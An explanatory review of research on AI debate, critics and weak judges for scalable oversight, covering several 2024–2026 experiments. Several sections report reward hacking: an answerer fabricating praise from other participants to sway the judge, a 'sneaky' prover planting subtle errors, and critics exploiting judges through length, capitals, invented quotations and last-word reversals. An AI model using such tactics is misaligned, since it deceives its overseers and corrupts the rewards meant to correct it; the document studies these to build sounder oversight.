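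The next table gives the results for all five pairs of models. "Own checking" is the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which the judge checked something itself, such as by tracing the code.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in macro-F1 points | Same verdict with and without rebuttals | Own checking in consultancy | Own checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 96.3% | 99% | 98% |
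| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 99.2% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 93.6% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 86.6% | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs. It made no measurable difference in the last two, though the tests might not have detected a gain smaller than about three to five points. The first figure, for the larger Qwen pair, depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. The researchers consider 7.3 the more reliable estimate.

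Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. With Gemini, approvals of wrong answers fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts, while rejections of right answers barely rose. For training, reducing approvals of wrong answers is more useful than reducing rejections of right ones, because approved wrong answers earn reward.

The rebuttals contributed almost nothing to these gains. In the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, and the macro-F1 scores did not differ significantly. Rebuttals changed more verdicts in the smallest pair, turning 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections. The judge became more lenient but hardly more accurate, because it approved more wrong answers as well as more right ones. A full debate between copies of Opus 4.6 also cost about $1.55 per puzzle,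 compared with $0.76 for the opening critique and verdict alone.

There were also few false objections to rebut. The critic in the larger Qwen pair objected to a correct program in only 3.5% of debates, so perfect defences against those objections could have corrected at most 3.5% of verdicts. The critic in the Gemini pair did so in 0.8% of debates.

Such objections did occur, though. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that it would print −1 instead of 3. The answerer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

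### When a judge can use a critique

People often justify using critics by claiming that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In all five pairs, the stronger model solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone but assessed 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. Since every pair had this advantage, it can't explain why debate helped only some judges.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions better explained which pairs of critic and judge gained. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs without a gain, critic and judge were about equally accurate, and the judge often repeated or summarised the critic's opinion without testing it.

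*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a success on a problem called "Construct a tree". Given a number of points, n, and a total, s, a program must connect the points into a tree whose branch sizes add up to s, where a branch is any point together with everything below it. The answerer's program rejected totals below n as impossible, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. This occurs when all the other points hang directly from the root, so that the root's branch has n points and each of the other n − 1 branches has one.

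Without the critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and a trivial case, ticked them off in a table and approved the program. The critic's argument about the smallest total reduced the check of a long program to one small calculation. The judge worked out the bound for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total there is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have reported that no tree exists, and the judge rejected it.

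The gpt-oss judge failed on an easier objection. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic's final speech added decisive information by identifying this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge never compared the objection with the code. It wrote in a table that the code had a special case for 0, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

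Having a critic seems to have made the weaker judges do less checking of their own. When the gpt-oss judge saw only an answer, it did its own checking for 67% of its correct verdicts. Adding the critic's opening cut this to 16%. The rate rose to 31% in full debates, so the rebuttals may have prompted some extra checking, but the verdicts were no better. These rates come from a Claude Opus model that labelled samples of transcripts. No person checked its labels, but the drop from 67% to 16% is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

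Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. All the puzzle pairs also used commercial models, while all the programming pairs used open-weight models. The researchers recommend measuring both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on a critic for a new kind of task.

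A further test supports the idea that the critic needs knowledge the judge lacks. When the researchers replaced the smaller Qwen judge with the model used as the critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scores hardly changed, while the judge did much better in consultancy.

In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts. If the critic were known to be honest, one could therefore skip the judge and ask the critic whether it agrees with the answer. A separate judge matters when the critic might mislead, but this experiment did little to test that case. The critic was free to agree with the answer, and the instructions for the programming tasks described a "collaborative" review that both sides could win.

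One reader made a similar objection in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, calling the method "a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that their debate was not adversarial. The result strongly supports asking a second, cooperative model to check an answer, but it is much weaker evidence on whether replies are needed when the critic is trying to win.

### Searching for the strongest critique

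In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to argue that every solution was wrong and forbade it to concede. The same model could then write a rebuttal, which had to defend the solution even if it was wrong. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was right, and the probability it gave to "yes" became the solution's score.

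The experiment imitates training by selecting among finished texts. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for about $500. The researchers then calculated which solution would win if each side picked its best move from increasingly large samples. They measured how often the winning solution was right, rather than how often the judge's verdicts were.

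Without a critic, the selected solution is the one the judge scores highest. With the strongest critic, it is the one whose score holds up best against the most damaging critique, or

max over solutions a of (min over critiques c of J(a, c))

where J is the judge's score. This is a practical version of the two-move debate. An ordinary critic, which doesn't pick its best attempt, lowers each solution's score by the average effect of its critiques.

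An invented example with two solutions and three critiques of each shows how these rules can differ.

| Solution | Judge alone | Scores after three critiques | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| B, right | 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The judge picks A without a critic and B with either kind of critic, so searching for the strongest critique changes the scores but not the outcome.

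Arcadia Alignment found much the same pattern on 28 questions from three sources: programming problems, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs for the proof checker Lean. When the answerer optimised against the judge alone on programming problems, its solutions won more often but were correct less often, a clear case of reward hacking. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this on the programming problems and also helped on the Lean proofs. Picking the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference on average.

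Results on some problems differed from the average. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. On another problem, no critique contained a working counterexample, and picking the most persuasive critique made the selected solutions worse.

The published example of a strong critique also shows that an inaccurate critique can persuade a judge. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. The critique considered a centre with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and stated that the true value is 4. The judge then lowered the program's score to zero. The formula is wrong, so the verdict was right, but it was based partly on a false calculation. The true value is 5: one step to reach the first neighbour, then an average of two return trips of two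 steps each to find the other.

Rebuttals mattered much more here than in Elasky and colleagues' tests. They made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1, even compared with an answerer that had more room to think. On Lean proofs, rebuttals raised the answerer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the judge was accepting defences of wrong proofs.

One likely reason for the difference is that these critics also had to attack correct answers, which gave honest rebuttals false criticisms to correct. Sonnet also wrote its critiques without hidden reasoning, and often listed several supposed flaws before withdrawing them and settling on a real one, which could make a judge distrust a valid critique. The judge's one-word verdicts seem less important, because letting the judge reason first barely changed the programming results.

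The experiment can't rule out a benefit from stronger critics, because it used few questions and the estimates became noisier as the researchers selected critiques more aggressively. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging one did little except on programming problems with rebuttals. For the tasks tested, averaging over several ordinary critiques appears to be a better use of computing power than searching for the most damaging one.

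### Human judges and model judges

People may use a debate differently from models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement, and another argued for a false statement about the same subject. Each spoke three times, in at most 100 words. Participants chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half began with a false general belief about the subject.

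Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single model argued for either the true or the false statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the two groups started ten points apart, debate's advantage looks larger when comparing changes in accuracy than when comparing final scores. After the debate, more than two in five people still chose the false statement, although one debater had argued against it throughout.

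Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with one another added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false or a true general belief, as the human participants did. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

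The title therefore overstates the contrast, since debate did help some models. Carro and colleagues suggest that most models had already learned the relevant facts in training and so had little room to improve, while people learned something new from the debaters. This fits the evidence from code and puzzles that a judge gains most from a critic with more knowledge than its own. But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma had plenty of room to improve and got worse. It may have been too weak to distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

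Because every debate had three turns per side, the study doesn't show whether people would have done as well after one turn. Still, its results make it risky to assume that people would ignore rebuttals just because model judges did. A person who can't check a fact may need to see how each side answers the other, while a model that can trace a program may only need to be told which input to try.

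### What changes when the models train

All these experiments used models that had already finished training, which probably favours the single critique. A critic trained to convince the judge may invent more false objections, which would make replies matter more. But an answerer rewarded for its rebuttals could also learn to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, as Sonnet's rebuttals already did on the Lean proofs.

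Arcadia Alignment's selection method reproduces some of this pressure by picking the best of 20 solutions to each question separately. Training changes how a model behaves on every question, so the model could learn a style of argument that fools the judge on all of them, which selecting solutions one question at a time can't reveal.

Speeches that leave the judge's accuracy unchanged might still be useful in training. The researchers at Arcadia point out that a judge can make many mistakes and still improve the answerer, as long as its scores are informative on average. Elasky and colleagues add that later speeches might lead models to explore a wider range of arguments, an effect that a test of finished models can't detect. To find out whether the extra speeches help, researchers have to train models with and without them and compare the answers the models learn to give. *Debate Training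 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes debate training of this general kind, in which a weak judge stays fixed while the stronger model learns.

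## Training an answering model against a critic

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found it too expensive to test whether training on critic-assisted ratings produces a better answering model. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a version of that test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used a weak model in place of human raters and, unlike OpenAI, trained the critic as the answering model's opponent. Two earlier projects had also trained answering models against a model that looks for faults, though neither used debate.

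### Solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained GPT-4-family models at OpenAI on school maths problems with known answers. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

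The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which scores each solution on how likely it is to be right. The answerer, or prover, is instructed to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns the most when the verifier gives a high score to a correct solution in the helpful role, or to a wrong one in the sneaky role. Each round starts with a new verifier, which trains on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds and so learns to recognise tricks that worked before. The prover then trains against it.

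Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its solutions went from containing several obvious mistakes to containing a single subtle one. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this gap a legibility tax and suggest that developers could reduce it by letting one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution for readers.

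The method worked when the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict such a similar verifier's mistakes.

This verifier is a discriminator because it gives a score without an explanation. The training depends on knowing the true answers. The sneaky prover is closer to earlier work on critics because it automatically produces flawed answers, which CriticGPT's contractors made by hand. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using these answers to train critics.

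### Checking whether the faults are real

A mathematical proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps, so a known answer is not enough to grade it. For this task, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that does write critiques. It lists the problems it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs in the same way. As long as it followed the required format, the verifier earned

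reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

This formula rewards invented faults. Suppose a proof divides by zero in step 4 and the mathematicians score it 0. A verifier that misses this error, invents one in step 2 and scores the proof 0 earns the full reward.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's critiques as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with an invented fault could earn no reward. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier awarded those grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the improvement may be reward hacking.

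The answerer trained on the verifier's scores. It also had to criticise its own proof, and its total reward was

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × reward for the self-critique

The answerer received the self-critique's share of the reward only if it scored its proof accurately and reported real faults. Assuming the meta-verifier gives the self-critique full marks, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Answerer's score for its own proof | Total reward |
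|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

An answerer that has written a hopeless proof therefore does better by admitting that the proof fails. Debate gives no such incentive, because a debater who admits a fatal error loses.

As the answerer improved, its errors became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. Each proof received the lowest score backed by enough confirmed critiques, or full marks if no critique was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores replaced the mathematicians' labels entirely. The procedure assumes that confirming a stated fault is easier than finding it.

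The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Both results relied on extensive search, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 critiques of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. They show that the whole system works, but not how much the critiques contributed compared with the search.

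### A debate in which both sides learn

Shao and colleagues rewarded their verifier for accuracy, whereas Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for winning. Their game has three steps:

1. Alice reads a competition maths problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times, independently.

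Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment and solved about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and quickly overtook it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results of the debate training.

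In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael had already trained models to debate. They assigned each debater one of two answers to a reading question and measured how accurately the judge chose between them. In the newer experiment, Alice picks her own answer, so it can measure whether her answers improve.

The table compares debate with two alternatives, one without a critic and one that rewards Alice directly for matching the true answer.

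| What determines Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers gives a rough upper limit. Before rounding, debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between the judge alone and that limit.

The gain of two percentage points is small, but the table understates the practical advantage of debate because the critic mattered more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy soon began to fall while her reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak through many more steps of training. Developers usually rely on an AI judge because they have no true answers, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, they would reach 72.6%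 only by stopping training at the right moment, largely by luck.

The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers that the judge approves, and FN is the number of right answers that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers that it approves, and TN is the number of wrong answers that it rejects. This invented example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

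| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 85% | 0.63 |
| After hacking | 69 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 71% | 0.14 |

Like macro-F1, the MCC is low for a judge that looks accurate only because it approves almost everything. Alice learns very little from such a judge's verdicts. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed high for much longer with one.

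The main comparison covers three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one on true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warned that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking, so it may account for some of the extra stability.

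### What Alice and Bob learned to write

In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice, trained without a critic, assumed that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. Under that assumption, the order depends only on which of the seven earlier letters remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. If k older letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and the total over all choices of older letters is 704.

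Alice's solution also included made-up praise from other participants. In it, Bob, who did not take part, found no flaws, and the judge called the reasoning simple and correct. The real judge repeated her argument and approved the answer. By 30% of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of Alice's solutions impersonated other participants in this way. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

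Alice did not pick up these habits when she trained against Bob, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, she had to minimise the product of two expressions that add up to 8. Her method needed a cubic equation to have three positive solutions. She found the lowest value that passed one necessary test for this and assumed it was attainable. Bob replied that the cubic has only one real solution at this value, and the judge checked his claim and ruled against her. The error was easy to miss because her answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97.

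Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to nitpick the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. He often conceded that Alice was right early in training, but rarely did later. One version of his instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Bob ended up behaving the same way with both, because he was rewarded only for winning.

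The reward also overrode the researchers' instructions to Alice to give wrong answers and fool the judge. Training brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. In an early transcript, she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive through training might not stop so readily.

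Reward hacking spreads so fast because a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on all of them, while mathematical skill carries over less. Accuracy rewards rose much more on the problems a model had trained on than on new ones, but rewards from the judge rose almost equally on both.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues paired each version of Alice and Bob with slightly earlier and later versions of the opponent. Both improved at first, then levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of cycling.

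### Critics that exploit the judge

In the first training attempts, nothing limited the length of Bob's critiques. They grew long, and Bob won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to a blog post by the researchers, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words Bob occasionally dominated and became more aggressive, using bold type and capitals and announcing catastrophic errors.

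They now think that a critic trained this way will exploit the judge by default. CriticGPT's hallucinated bugs were mistakes that its training had failed to remove, whereas Bob's training rewards false claims whenever the judge believes them. Bob also speaks second, so he can tailor his attack to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for every possible attack. A 150-word limit reduces the problem, but some real errors take longer to explain.

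Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment in which Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained an answerer and a critic on maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. The answerer became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to attack correct solutions too. The critic called them incomplete or insufficient in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to approve the solution in its first critique and condemn it in its second, when the answerer could no longer reply.

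The answerer could improve even though the judge rejected so much correct work, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose correct solutions score 0.15 on average and wrong ones 0.05. Both lose most of their debates, but the correct ones still score higher, so the answerer learns to write more of them. This stops working if the critic wins every time, since all attempts then score the same. That may be why Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit.

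The two experiments differ in several ways:

- **Difficulty.** The model that Wells and colleagues started with, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems. They capped its reasoning at 768 tokens, and Kenton and colleagues think they did so to leave room for improvement. Some of its later gain may therefore have come from learning to fit familiar work into less space. The Gemini model could reason at greater length and still had much to learn.
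- **Length of critiques.** The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, several times as much as Bob's 150 words.
- **The judge.** The weaker of the two Qwen-experiment judges, Llama 3.1 8B, gave in to the critic quickly. The stronger one, the Qwen model itself, gave in more slowly.

The limit on critiques is probably the most important difference between the experiments, since Bob exploited the judge in much the same way without that limit. Speaking last can't explain the different outcomes, because Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment. The Qwen results are preliminary, and their main comparison used only one random seed.

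Another approach is to replace the judge, which the critic can persuade, with an external validator. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic identifies a requirement that the answer probably fails to meet, the validator checks whether the answer meets it, and both models train on the result. For the file function, the critic might write that the program opens files in /safedir_private, and the validator could run the program to find out. Capitals and bold type in the critique would not affect that test. But this method only works for complaints that a validator can check, and debate is meant to help with harder ones.

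### Rebuttals and weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested finished models and found that rebuttals contributed almost nothing. In preliminary training runs with the usual judge, Kenton and colleagues also found no advantage in letting Alice reply to Bob.

The result changed when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The judge then had little chance of solving the problems itself. Without a critic, Alice quickly learned to fool the judge. A critique slowed this, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice became almost as accurate as with the stronger judge and a critique alone.

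The rebuttal helped because Bob had learned to bluff. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the weakened judge often accepted these claims. In one debate, Alice had solved a pair of equations correctly, and Bob urged the judge to scrutinise one of her derivatives without saying what was wrong with it. She replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge ruled in her favour. Like Bob, Alice learned to use capitals and accuse her opponent in some of her rebuttals, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it heard from both sides.

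This result supports the original case for longer debates, at least for judges that can't check a critique themselves. But the researchers had weakened the judge on purpose, and a person with time to think may behave differently.

### Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth

Bob's reward stopped rising fairly early in training, so the researchers tested whether he could do better if they stopped training Alice and based his rewards on the true answers. In one version, he only had to say whether her answer was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to defend Alice's correct answers and expose her wrong ones, and he improved only slowly.

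Bob could therefore learn to recognise many errors that he struggled to convey to the judge. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured a similar gap between detecting and explaining flaws, but the cause here may be different. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. If so, improving the critic would not be enough unless the judge also improved.

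In preliminary runs, the researchers also tried debate with a frozen critic, which did no better than training without a critic and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic must learn alongside the answerer. This matters for critics like CriticGPT, because a company that used a fixed critic to help its raters would be training its answerer against an opponent that doesn't learn.

The evidence is thin, though, because the paper describes these runs in a single sentence. The evidence also seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic provided most of the benefit and a stronger one added little. The results may differ because an answerer in training can learn which errors a fixed critic misses and exploit them on every problem. Selecting among finished solutions would not reveal this.

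Two simpler remedies also failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as raters do in RLHF, led to faster reward hacking than showing it one. Writing in short numbered steps lowered Alice's peak accuracy, and the judge's verdicts later deteriorated more than they did without the steps.

### When only the answer survives

After training, the DeepMind team would keep only Alice's opening answer. The blog post compares Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not it is true. Even if Bob lies, the researchers would consider the debate to be working as intended if Alice's answers are correct and aligned.

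The priority is reversed for CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer, because people read and act on their critiques. A developer would have little use for a reviewer that rarely concedes, nitpicks the wording of the request and emphatically calls flaws irrefutable. Training a critic to win can therefore improve the answerer while making the critic less helpful to people. A company that wanted both a better answerer and a helpful critic might need two critics. OpenAI similarly keeps its training checks separate from the reviewer that developers see.

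Critiques also had less chance to help on these maths problems than they might have on other tasks. The judge had to decide only whether Alice's final answer was right, and a faulty derivation can still end in the right number, so even after Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. If the task were to judge the proof itself, one confirmed error would be enough to reject it.

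Many important tasks lack the definite answers that maths has. A judge may find it much harder to resist a plausible but misleading argument about whether a research plan is sound or a piece of code is easy to maintain. Success would also be harder to measure, because researchers would have no true answers to compare with. The DeepMind team suggests training smaller models through debate on such tasks, and using a more powerful judge that plays no part in the training to estimate whether the answers have really improved.
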